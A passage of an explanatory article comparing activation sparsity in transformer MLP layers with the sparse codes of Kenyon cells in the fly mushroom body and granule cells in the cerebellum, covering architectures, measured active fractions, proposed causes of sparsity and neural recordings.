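# Activation sparsity in transformer MLP layers compared with granule cell and Kenyon cell codes

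## A transformer's MLP layer and the brain's expansion layers

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a larger hidden layer, traditionally four times the size, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original size. In some trained transformers, only a few per cent of the hidden layer's entries are above zero for a given token.

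Two much-studied parts of animal brains pass signals from relatively few inputs through a much larger layer of neurons to relatively few outputs. In the mushroom body, the insect brain's centre for associative learning, roughly 150 neurons that carry smells feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and a few dozen neurons carry the result onward. In the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the vertebrate brain that helps coordinate movement, incoming fibres feed a far larger number of granule cells, which feed far fewer Purkinje cells. In experiments, few Kenyon cells respond to any one smell. Theorists have expected the same of granule cells since about 1970, though some recent recordings suggest otherwise.

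Whether the resemblance helps us understand language models depends on how closely the two match in detail. Size and wiring are the easiest details to compare.

### The MLP layer

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the layer as

y = V σ(Kᵀx)

where x is the token's vector of d numbers, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. The same thing written out as a sum shows what each hidden unit does:

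y = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … 

Hidden unit i has an input weight vector kᵢ, often called its key, and an output weight vector vᵢ, its value. The unit takes the dot product of kᵢ with x, which is large when x points in the direction of kᵢ, and the function σ turns the result into an activation. The unit contributes vᵢ multiplied by its activation, so a unit with an activation of zero contributes nothing. In the Base-size models that Li and colleagues studied, d is 768 and the hidden layer has 3,072 units, so the expansion ratio (units in the wide layer divided by its inputs) is 4. Every hidden unit has a weight for each of the 768 entries of x, and training adjusts all of K and V.

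The output y also has d entries, because the layer adds it to the token's vector. Attention blocks add their outputs to the same vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the residual stream, usually after some rescaling. T5-Base, a text model with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, has 24 MLPs, each with its own K and V.

Whether a hidden unit counts as active depends on σ. The simplest choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit is either on or exactly zero. Many models, including GPT-2 and BERT, instead use GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but it dips to about −0.17 in between. A GELU unit almost never outputs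 exactly zero, so counting active units requires a cut-off. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing GELU with ReLU in their vision model, which lowered its accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58%.

Most open-weight language models of recent years, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated form called SwiGLU:

y = V (swish(Gᵀx) ⊙ Kᵀx), with swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and G is a third weight matrix. Each hidden unit has two input vectors, one in K and one in G, and its activation is the product of the values they produce. When the gate is near zero, the unit is nearly silent, whatever the other value is. The product can also be well below zero, and the unit then subtracts its value vector. Nothing in a brain corresponds directly to this, since a cell cannot fire at a negative rate. Designers often shrink the hidden layer to about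 8/3 of d, an expansion ratio of roughly 2.7, so that the three matrices have no more parameters than the original two.

### The fly's mushroom body

Most of the exact numbers for Kenyon cells come from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In the fly, smell-sensing neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small knot of tissue. Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues (2020), in *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, count 54 glomeruli. About 150 projection neurons, each receiving input from a single glomerulus, carry the signals to the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells in each hemisphere.

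A Kenyon cell has a handful of claw-shaped dendrites, each wrapped around a terminal of one projection neuron. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of six claws per cell, based on a connectome, a map of neurons and synapses traced in electron microscope images. Elkahlah and colleagues report an average of five and a range of 3 to 10, with medians of about seven, five and three for the main classes of Kenyon cell. A cell fires only when several of its inputs are active at once. Which inputs it gets is largely random, and the combinations differ between the two hemispheres of one fly. But the connectome does contain some order. For example, about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input.

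Kenyon cell counts vary considerably around the round figure of 2,000. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports 1,917 Kenyon cells in one hemisphere of one fly, and 2,580 and 2,597 in the two hemispheres of another. Most of the extra cells belong to one class. Cells of that class sample just under six types of projection neuron on average in the fly with more of them, compared with almost nine in the other fly. So although "about six inputs" is a fair summary of the species, it describes individual cells poorly.

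The mushroom body has few output neurons. According to *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, 34 output neurons of 21 types carry its signals to the rest of each hemisphere. The later connectome added 14 types of "atypical" output neuron, which also receive signals from outside the mushroom body, but output neurons are still far fewer than Kenyon cells. Learning takes place at the synapses between the two, where dopamine neurons weaken the connections from active Kenyon cells onto particular output neurons when a smell coincides with reward or punishment.

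### The cerebellum's granule layer

Mossy fibres bring sensory and motor signals into the cerebellum from the brainstem and spinal cord. Each fibre has swollen terminals called rosettes along its length, and granule cells wrap claw-like dendrites around them, much as Kenyon cells do with projection neurons. Granule cells then send long parallel axons across the dendrites of Purkinje cells, the only output of the cerebellar cortex.

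Counts of inputs per granule cell agree well. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, give a range of two to seven and an average of about four, which has been conserved since the first fish. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, traced 53 complete granule cells in a mouse and found an average of 4.00 inputs per cell, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Pairs of cells shared inputs less often than they would if each cell connected at random to the inputs its dendrites could reach. An earlier reconstruction found more sharing than chance, so random wiring is only an approximation here too.

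Published figures for the expansion ratio vary widely. *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation* (Kita, Albergaria and colleagues, 2021) cites about 200 granule cells per mossy fibre. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) uses counts from the cat, where about 200,000 granule cells and 7,000 mossy fibres feed a single Purkinje cell, a ratio of 29 to 1. In the rat, Billings and colleagues measured 2.9 granule cells per rosette. *When Less Is More*, a Simons Foundation article on the work of the theorist Larry Abbott, gives a ratio of about 20 for both the mushroom body and the cerebellum.

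Much of this spread comes from whether people count mossy fibres or their rosettes as inputs. A single fibre has many of these swellings, each contacting about 12 granule cells, so counting fibres gives a higher ratio of granule cells to inputs. If ratios of 200 granule cells per fibre and 2.9 per rosette both held in the same animal, an average fibre would have about 70 rosettes.

The ratio of granule cells to inputs also depends on the size of the sample. A single granule cell has four inputs, a ratio of one to four. The 53 mouse cells had 166 input terminals between them, or about a third of a cell per input. As the sample grows, more of the new cells share fibres already counted, so the ratio rises. The granule cells that feed one Purkinje cell are a large sample but only a small part of the cerebellum, so their ratio should be lower than the whole cerebellum's 200.

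The count per Purkinje cell is probably the fairest one to compare with an MLP. Each entry of y is a weighted sum over all the hidden units, and a Purkinje cell likewise sums over the granule cells that reach it. The comparable ratio is therefore the number of units that one output sums over, divided by the number of separate inputs that drive those units. This ratio is 4 for a classic MLP and 29 for the cat. The fly's ratio also depends on what is counted. Its 2,000 Kenyon cells and 150 projection neurons give a ratio of 13, but projection neurons from one glomerulus carry much the same signal, and dividing by the 54 glomeruli instead gives 37.

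| | MLP layer (T5-Base) | Fly mushroom body (one hemisphere) | Cerebellum (cells feeding one Purkinje cell, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the layer | 768 dimensions | about 150 projection neurons | about 7,000 mossy fibres |
| Width | 3,072 hidden units | about 2,000 Kenyon cells | about 200,000 granule cells |
| Expansion ratio | 4 | about 13 (37 by glomerulus) | about 29 (other counts: 2.9 to 200) |
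| Inputs per unit | all 768 | about 6 | about 4 |
| Outputs | 768 dimensions | 34 output neurons | 1 Purkinje cell |

A transformer's MLP layer differs from the brain's expansion layers more in its connectivity than in its expansion ratio. Each hidden unit has a weight for every entry of the residual stream, while a Kenyon cell gets signals from about one projection neuron in 25 and a granule cell from a tiny fraction of the mossy fibres. The output connections differ even more. Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal degrees of synaptic connectivity*, put the difference between the number of inputs to a Purkinje cell and to a granule cell at five orders of magnitude. In an MLP with 768 weights into each hidden unit and 3,072 into each output entry, the difference is a factor of four. Neuroscientists use "expansion layer" for a wide layer between a small input and a much smaller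 output, whereas an MLP's output is as large as its input.

### Terms for sparse codes

"Sparse" has at least two meanings, which papers sometimes conflate. The active fraction is the share of units that are active for one input. If 307 of 3,072 hidden units are above zero for a token, the active fraction is 10%. Xie and colleagues call the average of this fraction the coding level. Lifetime sparseness describes one unit's responses across many inputs. A Kenyon cell that responds to three smells out of a hundred has high lifetime sparseness. The average share of units active per input equals the average share of inputs that activate each unit, but activity can be spread very differently across units than across inputs. For example, if the same 5% of units were active for every input and the rest never were, the active fraction would be 5%, as in a sparse code, but every input would activate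 exactly the same units.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors), so that the dot product of an activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

Feature superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions or units, which makes the features interfere with one another. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so the scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

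In neuroscience, a cell has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of variables. For example, a granule cell might fire when the arm moves left during a tone but not for the movement or the tone alone. Polysemantic units in machine learning sound similar, but these are hidden units that respond to any one of several unrelated features, such as Korean text or a list of chemical names, without needing the features to occur together.

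### Who has drawn the comparison

Li and colleagues note in passing that sparse activation in trained transformers resembles the sparse firing of biological brains. They add that the sparsity in transformers arises without explicit design, whereas earlier work produced sparse units by adding a penalty during training. They compare transformers with brains in general, and their experiments do not depend on the details of any one circuit.

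In their review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024) note that machine learning widely uses the same expand-and-converge structure, where the expansion layer is called a "hidden" layer. Their examples include reservoir computing and extreme learning machines, which leave the weights into the wide layer random and train only the weights out of it. In the Simons Foundation article, Abbott compares the cerebellum to extreme learning, because its plasticity occurs at particular synapses, and the cerebral cortex to deep learning, because its plasticity is spread across the whole circuit. A transformer trains both the weights into its wide layer (K) and the weights out of it (V), so Abbott's distinction groups it with the cortex. This makes it harder to explain a transformer's MLP layers by analogy with granule cells.

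Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) turned the comparison into a model in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*. They started from sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's theory of how brains might store patterns, and rebuilt a small MLP to more closely resemble a cerebellum-like circuit. Their version keeps only the most active hidden units and allows only positive weights. It also has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), because they reasoned that granule cells lack the steady baseline firing these terms would imply. They tested it on images in a network with one hidden layer, not in a transformer. The layer had 10,000 units for 256 inputs, an expansion ratio of 39, which is much nearer to the fly's than to a language model's.

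## How sparse a transformer's hidden layer is, and why

Before training, about half of an MLP layer's hidden units are active after the ReLU, because the weights are random and the dot product of a key with a token's vector is about as likely to be negative as positive. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base on C4, a large collection of web text, by deleting stretches of text and having the model fill them in. During training, the active fraction fell from about 50% to an average of 2.7% across the model's 24 MLP layers, or about 83 of 3,072 hidden units per layer. The sparsest layer ended with 1.1% of its units active and the densest with 12.0%.

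### Active fractions in ReLU models

By the same measurement, an average of 6.3% of hidden units were active in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with layers of the same size, and less than 10% in two BERT models. T5's active fractions were nearly the same on held-out text as on training text, and they changed little after Li and colleagues trained the model further to answer questions. Other architectures were less sparse. ResNets, an older type of image network, had more than 10% of units active in every layer. In MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, more than half of the hidden units were active in the MLPs that mix information between image positions. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers, with only 384 units each, may be too small to become sparse.

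Sparsity also depends on a transformer's size. When Li and colleagues changed only the depth of T5, many middle layers of a 32-layer encoder had fewer than 1% of their hidden units active, while every layer of the shallower encoders stayed above 1%. When they changed only the width of the hidden layer, wider layers had a lower active fraction but more active units, so "larger models are sparser" is true only of the fraction. For example, if doubling T5-Base's hidden layer to 6,144 units cut the active fraction from 2.7% to 2%, the number of active units would still rise from 83 to 123.

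Later measurements cover models closer to current practice. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined Nemotron-H 8B, an NVIDIA language model with 24 MLP layers that each expand 4,096 inputs to 21,504 hidden units. Its nonlinearity is squared ReLU, which squares the output of an ordinary ReLU and so is zero for the same inputs. On average, about 7.3% of hidden units were active, and even the densest of 256 batches of evaluation text reached only 8.2%. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model with 162 million parameters and the same nonlinearity, the active fraction fell during training from about 50% to 18%.

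Gated layers can be sparse too, if the gate has a hard zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. Its design follows Llama and Qwen, except that ReLU replaces swish on the gate, so a unit's activation is exactly zero whenever the gate's input is negative. On average, 911 of the 5,632 hidden units in a layer were active, or 16%. (A unit with an open gate can still have a negative activation, and these counts include it.)

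*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), a computer-security paper, reports that in several models with ReLU or squared ReLU, the average hidden unit was active on between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. The share of tokens on which a unit is active, averaged over all units, equals the average fraction of units active on a token, so this range can be compared directly with the figures above.

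| Model | Nonlinearity | Hidden units per layer | Average active fraction | Active units per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 3,072 | 2.7% | about 83 | Li and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | 3,072 | 6.3% | about 190 | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H 8B | squared ReLU | 21,504 | 7.3% | about 1,560 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 1.5B gated model | ReLU on the gate | 5,632 | 16% | 911 | Cetin and colleagues |
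| 1.5B gated model with a mild sparsity penalty | ReLU on the gate | 5,632 | 0.5% | 29 | Cetin and colleagues |

The widely quoted figure of about 3% comes from T5-Base and is near the bottom of the range for models trained without a sparsity penalty. The number of active units varies even more than the percentage. One MLP layer of Nemotron-H has about 1,560 units active for a single token, which is not far short of the total number of Kenyon cells in one hemisphere of a fly's brain.

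### How few active units a model can work with

The last row of the table comes from an experiment with an L1 penalty, a term in the training objective proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values. Cetin and colleagues tried eight strengths of the penalty, from zero up to one that left less than one active unit per layer on average. At the strength they recommend, 29 units per layer remained active, about a thirtieth as many as without the penalty. The model's average accuracy on seven reasoning and common-sense tests fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 46.2%. Its cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by about 2%, from 2.255 to 2.297.

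Performance began to suffer when less than about 0.5% of units were active, but the exact point is uncertain. In their main discussion, Cetin and colleagues report essentially no loss in test accuracy up to a penalty 1.5 times the recommended one. In their comparison of gated and ungated models, however, accuracy fell to 44.8% at that strength. The recommended setting, with 0.5% of units active, seems to be close to the point where performance declines.

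Li and colleagues got a similar result with a Top-K transformer, which keeps the K largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training. T5 needed only 64 active units per layer to come close to its usual accuracy. The vision model needed 256, more than its natural average of about 190. It may have needed more than its average because a fixed limit restricts tokens that would otherwise activate many units.

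A moderate limit sometimes helped. A vision model restricted to 128 units classified clean images as well as the unrestricted model (74.83% against 74.85%), and it did better after training on data in which 80% of the labels were random (30.8% against 25.4%). An L1 penalty brought similar gains on noisy images until it was strong enough to reduce the active fraction to 1.6%, at which point accuracy on clean images fell to 73.2%. These experiments show that an ordinary model can do without many of its activations, but not that its sparsity arises because it is useful.

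### Variation by layer, unit, token and position

To check whether different tokens activate different units, which a low average doesn't show, Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through T5-Base. In the first encoder layer, a few units were active on around half of the tokens, but 93.5% of units were active on less than 10% of them. Every unit was active at least occasionally, the rarest on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the sample. So most units had high lifetime sparseness, and different tokens used different units. The other layers looked similar.

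In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden units per layer and found a quite different pattern. They counted active units over one token, a sequence of 512 tokens, and a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Layer | Active for one token | Active at least once in a sequence | Active at least once in a batch |
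|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first layer's active fraction was similar to that of the other layers, but nearly 87% of its units were silent throughout the batch. Almost a third of the remaining units were active for any given token, so activity among them was fairly dense. The last two layers had the lowest active fractions, and nearly all of their units were active at some point in the batch. Of the fifth-layer units that were active at all in a sequence, 90% were active on fewer than 4% of its tokens.

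T5's first layer had no dead units (units that never activate), while this model's first layer was mostly silent. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because 99% of T5's first-layer units were active on more than 1% of tokens, so a batch of 8,192 tokens would have activated nearly all of them. Width might explain some of it, since this model's first layer still used about 4,400 units in a batch, more than T5-Base has in a layer. But the two models also differ in their training task and learning rate, and no controlled comparison separates these factors.

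Wild and Anderson tested whether the model depended on its silent units. After 50,000 of one million training steps, they identified the units that were inactive throughout a batch, about 30% of all units, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of an unaltered run. When they instead silenced a random 30% of units, performance collapsed.

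Cetin and colleagues found that the first layers of their model were the least active. Activity rose to a peak in the first half of the network, around layer 13 without a penalty and around layer 6 with the recommended penalty, and then declined. T5 and the vision model showed nearly the reverse pattern, with the first few and last few layers denser than the middle ones. So there is no general rule about which layers of a transformer are sparsest.

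The number of active units also depends on the token. In the penalised model, which averaged under 30 active units per layer, some tokens activated more than ten times as many. The tokens with the fewest active units included pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". What follows these tokens is easy to predict. "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens with the most. The first few tokens of a text activated far more units than later ones, perhaps because attention has little earlier context to draw on. A fixed limit such as Top-K removes this variation by giving every token the same number of active units.

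### Models that use GELU or SwiGLU

The figures so far all rely on exact zeros, which GELU and SwiGLU almost never produce. Counting non-zero units is therefore a poor measure of sparsity in models that use them. Cetin and colleagues trained a second version of their 1.5-billion-parameter model with the usual swish gate instead of ReLU. All 5,632 of its hidden units were non-zero, an active fraction of 100% by the definition used for the ReLU version. The swish version was slightly better, with an average test accuracy of 47.1%, which gives model builders some reason to avoid exact zeros.

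The obvious remedy is to treat small activations as zero, but the result then depends heavily on what counts as small. For example, suppose that the input to a unit's nonlinearity varies across tokens like a normal variable with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1. With ReLU, the unit would be active on 6.7% of tokens. With GELU, the share depends on the rule:

- If "active" means an output above 0.1, the share is 4.7%.
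- If it means an output more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction, the share is 44%, because GELU dips below zero for moderately negative inputs.
- If the cut-off is 0.01 in either direction, the share is 87%.

The active fraction reported for a GELU or SwiGLU model depends on the cut-off used to count a unit as active, so it means little without that cut-off. Even the same cut-off may not be comparable between two layers whose activations differ in scale.

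Another approach is to rank the units by the length of the vector each adds to the output (the size of its activation times the length of its value vector) and count how many it takes to reach, say, 90% of the sum of the squared lengths. This avoids a fixed activation cut-off and adapts to the scale of each layer, but it ignores the directions of the value vectors. For example, if one unit adds a vector of length 10 and a hundred others add vectors of length 0.1, the large unit accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. If the small vectors point in random directions, they add up to a vector of length about 1, and ignoring them does little harm. If they all point the same way, they add up to a vector of length 10, as long as the large unit's.

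The most direct test is to set the small activations to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Jo and colleagues describe two ways engineers make such models sparse in practice: suppressing low activations while the model runs, or replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU and training the model further. The second method gives exact zeros, but it changes the model, so the resulting active fraction describes the original only indirectly.

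Some evidence suggests that smooth functions produce the same tendency as ReLU. Li and colleagues trained BERT models with several nonlinearities and plotted the distribution of the inputs to them. With GELU, as with ReLU, most inputs moved below zero during training. The same happened with the sigmoid function, whose output approaches zero for very negative inputs. It did not happen with tanh, whose output approaches −1, so a very negative input leaves a tanh unit strongly active. This suggests that the tendency depends on the function having a range of inputs where its output is near zero, as GELU and swish both do. These results still give no active fraction to compare with the 2.7% of T5 or a count of firing cells.

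### Training on random labels and random images

In a brain's expansion layer, inhibitory cells can suppress the activity of the whole population. A standard MLP layer has no such cells, so each unit's activation depends only on its own weights and the token's vector. Training must therefore somehow push most units' inputs below zero.

Li and colleagues considered three properties of the training data that might cause the sparsity, and tested each with the vision transformer and ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. Meaningful labels might organise the data so well that a few units suffice for each image, so they replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones. The active fraction fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the early layers became sparser still and the later layers denser, but every layer had fewer than 10% of its units active.

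Natural images might also produce sparsity because their content is much simpler than their number of pixels suggests. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced each image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but again every layer had fewer than 10% of its units active.

The remaining possibility is that large models have more capacity than they need to fit a limited set of examples. To rule out fitting, Li and colleagues generated a new random image with a new random label at every step. This had the largest effect, raising the active fraction in the middle layers to about 10–20%, although the first four layers became sparser than usual. Even 20% is far below the starting value of 50%, so Li and colleagues conclude that all three properties affect the level of sparsity but none fully explains it.

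The low active count in the experiment with unlimited random data might have a different cause from the low count in a language model. When labels are random and never repeat, an image carries no information about its label, and the best a network can do is make the same guess for every input. Hidden units that respond to the image only add error, so training can reduce error by turning them off. In much smaller networks with a single hidden layer, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unlimited random data stayed at chance and the active fraction fell to nearly zero. A language model, however, has plenty to learn, and its units are active on some tokens and not others in ways that help it predict text.

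The small networks also complicate the idea that spare capacity causes sparsity. On a fixed set of random images, the active fraction was low in very narrow networks, rose as the network became wide enough to start fitting the data, and fell again in wider ones. Wild and Anderson recorded how many units each layer used by the end of training, then trained a new model whose layers had only that many units. The new model left a similar share of its units unused and performed substantially worse. In the first layer, the original model used 7,455 of 32,768 units, and the narrower one used 1,364 of its 7,455. If the original model's unused units had been surplus, the narrower model should have used nearly all of its units. The number of unused units in a layer is thus not a reliable measure of how much capacity the layer could do without.

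### The gradient at the start of training

Since sparsity survived every change to the data, Li and colleagues looked for its origin in the training process. They proved a result about the first step of training, for a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a matrix V of output weights. The output is

f = σ(p₁) v₁ + σ(p₂) v₂ + …

where pᵢ is the input to unit i's ReLU and vᵢ is its value vector. Let t be the target output and let the loss be half the squared distance between f and t. For any active unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

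(f − t)·vᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(pⱼ)(vⱼ·vᵢ) − t·vᵢ

At the start of training, the value vectors are random, with a mean of zero, and independent of one another and of the target. Averaged over these random choices, every term except pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² comes to zero:

- The dot products between different value vectors are as often negative as positive, so the sum over the other units averages to zero.
- The target has no relation to vᵢ yet, so t·vᵢ averages to zero as well.
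- The squared length ‖vᵢ‖² is always positive, and so is pᵢ, because the unit is active.

The average gradient is therefore positive, so gradient descent reduces pᵢ on average. An untrained unit adds a random vector to the output, which is more likely to increase the error than to reduce it, so the easiest way to reduce the error early in training is to make the unit less active.

Li and colleagues prove the same result for the cross-entropy loss, which language models use. With this loss, the model turns f into probabilities, and the gradient becomes (probabilities − t)·vᵢ. An active unit raises the probabilities of the outcomes for which vᵢ has large entries. The probabilities are therefore positively related to vᵢ, and the average gradient is again positive.

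The proof holds only at the start of training, since after a few steps the value vectors are no longer independent of the targets. It covers a layer that feeds directly into the output, whereas most MLP layers in a transformer add to a residual stream that passes through many later blocks. The average gradient that lowers an activation also shrinks as pᵢ falls. If ‖vᵢ‖² is 1, the gradient is 2 for a unit at 2, 0.1 for a unit at 0.1, and zero for a unit at zero. The theorem therefore explains why active units become less active, but not why their inputs fall below zero, as they must for the units to count as inactive.

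Weight sharing across tokens could close this gap. Training adjusts the key kᵢ rather than pᵢ itself, and the same key determines the unit's input for every token. A training step that lowers kᵢ·x for a strongly activating token x therefore also lowers the unit's input for any other token whose vector has a positive dot product with x. If that input was just above zero, the step can push it below zero. The unit then has zero gradient for that token, so the token does nothing to raise the input again. Strongly activating tokens could in this way push a unit's input below zero for many others. This mechanism follows from the mathematics of the layer, but the theorem doesn't include it, and it would need its own test in a real transformer.

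Observations during training fit an early push of this kind. In BERT, the mean input to the nonlinearity started at zero and quickly became negative. In the model of Cetin and colleagues, sparsity settled at a low level after about 1,000 steps. Wild and Anderson found that the active fraction dropped first in the last layer, which most resembles the network in the proof, and then in each earlier layer, in nearly perfect order back towards the input.

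The effect of an L1 penalty also depends on when it is applied. In one variant, Cetin and colleagues trained their model for 5,000 steps without the penalty, then phased it in over another 5,000. The model ended with 108 active units, even though the penalty was 15 times as strong as the one that had given 29. Early training evidently has a lasting influence on how many units stay in use, although ordinary models have no explicit penalty of this kind.

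Units stop activating altogether on a different schedule. In Wild and Anderson's model, few did so during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, but many did later, especially in the first layer. Wild and Anderson argue that the model loses these units as it forms its features. The usual explanation for dead ReLU units is that an unusual batch causes a large update, which pushes a unit's input below zero for all tokens. Such updates should be most common when the learning rate is highest, so the timing is evidence against this explanation, though it doesn't identify the actual cause.

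### Noise, flat minima and weight decay

Three further explanations concern the whole of training, and their support in transformers is weaker. Each has a plausible mechanism.

If a small random disturbance ε reaches a layer's input, each active unit adds an error of (kᵢ·ε)vᵢ to the output, while an inactive unit whose input is well below zero adds none. A network trained under noise can therefore reduce its errors by keeping units off unless they are needed. Transformers train under noise, for example from dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step. Li and colleagues trained T5 with 10% dropout by default. They didn't compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without dropout, so their experiments don't show whether dropout contributes to sparsity.

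The second idea is that training favours sparse solutions because they tend to lie in flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. For a given token, a small change to the key or value of an inactive unit doesn't affect the output, so a sparser layer has fewer weights that matter to the output. Gradient descent with a large learning rate tends to avoid steep minima because its steps overshoot them. In a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, so the distance grows if ηh is greater than 2. A larger learning rate should therefore favour sparser solutions.

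Li and colleagues found sparser activations at larger learning rates in small one-hidden-layer networks. In a transformer, Wild and Anderson found that the share of units active at least once in a batch fell from 77% at a learning rate of 0.001 to 70% at 0.003, then stayed at 70% at 0.005. This share differs from the fraction of units active for one token, and the trend was mostly reversed in the third layer. The link between learning rate and sparsity has had some testing, but neither experiment measured flatness, so the claim that flatness explains the link remains a conjecture on this evidence.

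Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, cannot by itself turn off an active ReLU unit in a layer without bias terms, such as the one in Cetin and colleagues' model. Shrinking a key kᵢ by 10% also shrinks kᵢ·x by 10% but leaves its sign unchanged, so the unit stays active. Weight decay can turn the unit off only in combination with the gradient of the loss.

That combination probably favours using fewer units overall. Doubling a ReLU unit's key and halving its value leaves its contribution unchanged, so training can balance the two to keep the total penalty low. At the best balance, the penalty is proportional to ‖kᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, which grows in proportion to the unit's contribution, much as an L1 penalty does. This puts pressure on units that contribute little and could remove them entirely, which would help to explain silent units like those in Wild and Anderson's first layer.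 It is a weaker explanation for units that are each active on a few per cent of tokens. Cetin and colleagues' model had 16% of its units active despite a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1, and dropped to 0.5% only with the L1 penalty. Weight decay, at least at that strength, evidently can't replace a direct penalty on activations. Without a matching model trained with no weight decay, we don't know how much of the fall from 50% to 16% it accounts for.

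## How sparse Kenyon cell and granule cell codes are

A program can read every activation in a transformer, but neuroscientists have to record a sample of cells with electrodes or a microscope and decide how large a change counts as a response. A stricter threshold makes the measured code sparser, as it does for GELU units.

### Recordings from Kenyon cells

Much of the early evidence comes from electrode recordings in the locust brain, where about 800 projection neurons feed about 50,000 Kenyon cells. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (Jortner, 2013) summarises these recordings. Projection neurons fire 2.5 to 4 spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second even without an odour, and each one responds to many odours. Kenyon cells almost never fire without an odour. Each responds to only a few odours and with only a few spikes, but it responds reliably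 when the same odour returns.

Results in the fly are similar. *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* (2008) reports voltage recordings from inside single cells, which capture even changes too small to trigger a spike. Kenyon cells were far more selective than the projection neurons that feed them. Parnas and colleagues cite experiments in which odours activated an average of 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells. With about 150 projection neurons and 2,000 Kenyon cells, those shares come to roughly 90 and 120 cells. So the number of active cells changes little between the layers, and the code becomes sparser mainly because the second layer is much larger.

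In *Cellular-Resolution Population Imaging Reveals Robust Sparse Coding in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, Honegger, Campbell and Turner (2011) used a microscope to record more than 100 Kenyon cells at once, about 5% of the total, whereas electrodes reach only a few at a time. The cells contained GCaMP3, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a cell, as happens when the cell fires. The code was about equally sparse for single chemicals, artificial blends and complex natural smells. The code also stayed mostly the same across concentrations, which Honegger and colleagues attribute largely to the effect of recently smelled odours. Cells that responded to the same odour did not cluster together.

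In both locusts and flies, 5–10% of Kenyon cells are usually said to respond to an odour. *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) gives that range. According to Parnas and colleagues (2024), 5–10% of fly Kenyon cells respond reliably, while about 20% respond on some presentations of an odour but not others. The share active on a single presentation can therefore exceed 10%. For example, if 7% of cells responded every time and another 20% responded a third of the time, an average presentation would activate about 14%.

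Kenyon cells are also sparse in time. Each active cell fires only a few spikes, mostly when an odour begins, even if the odour lasts for seconds. *Circuit and Cellular Mechanisms Facilitate the Transformation from Dense to Sparse Coding* (Betkiewicz, Lindner and Nawrot, 2020) distinguishes this temporal sparseness from the share of cells that fire at all. An MLP layer has no equivalent of temporal sparseness, because it computes a single activation per unit for each token.

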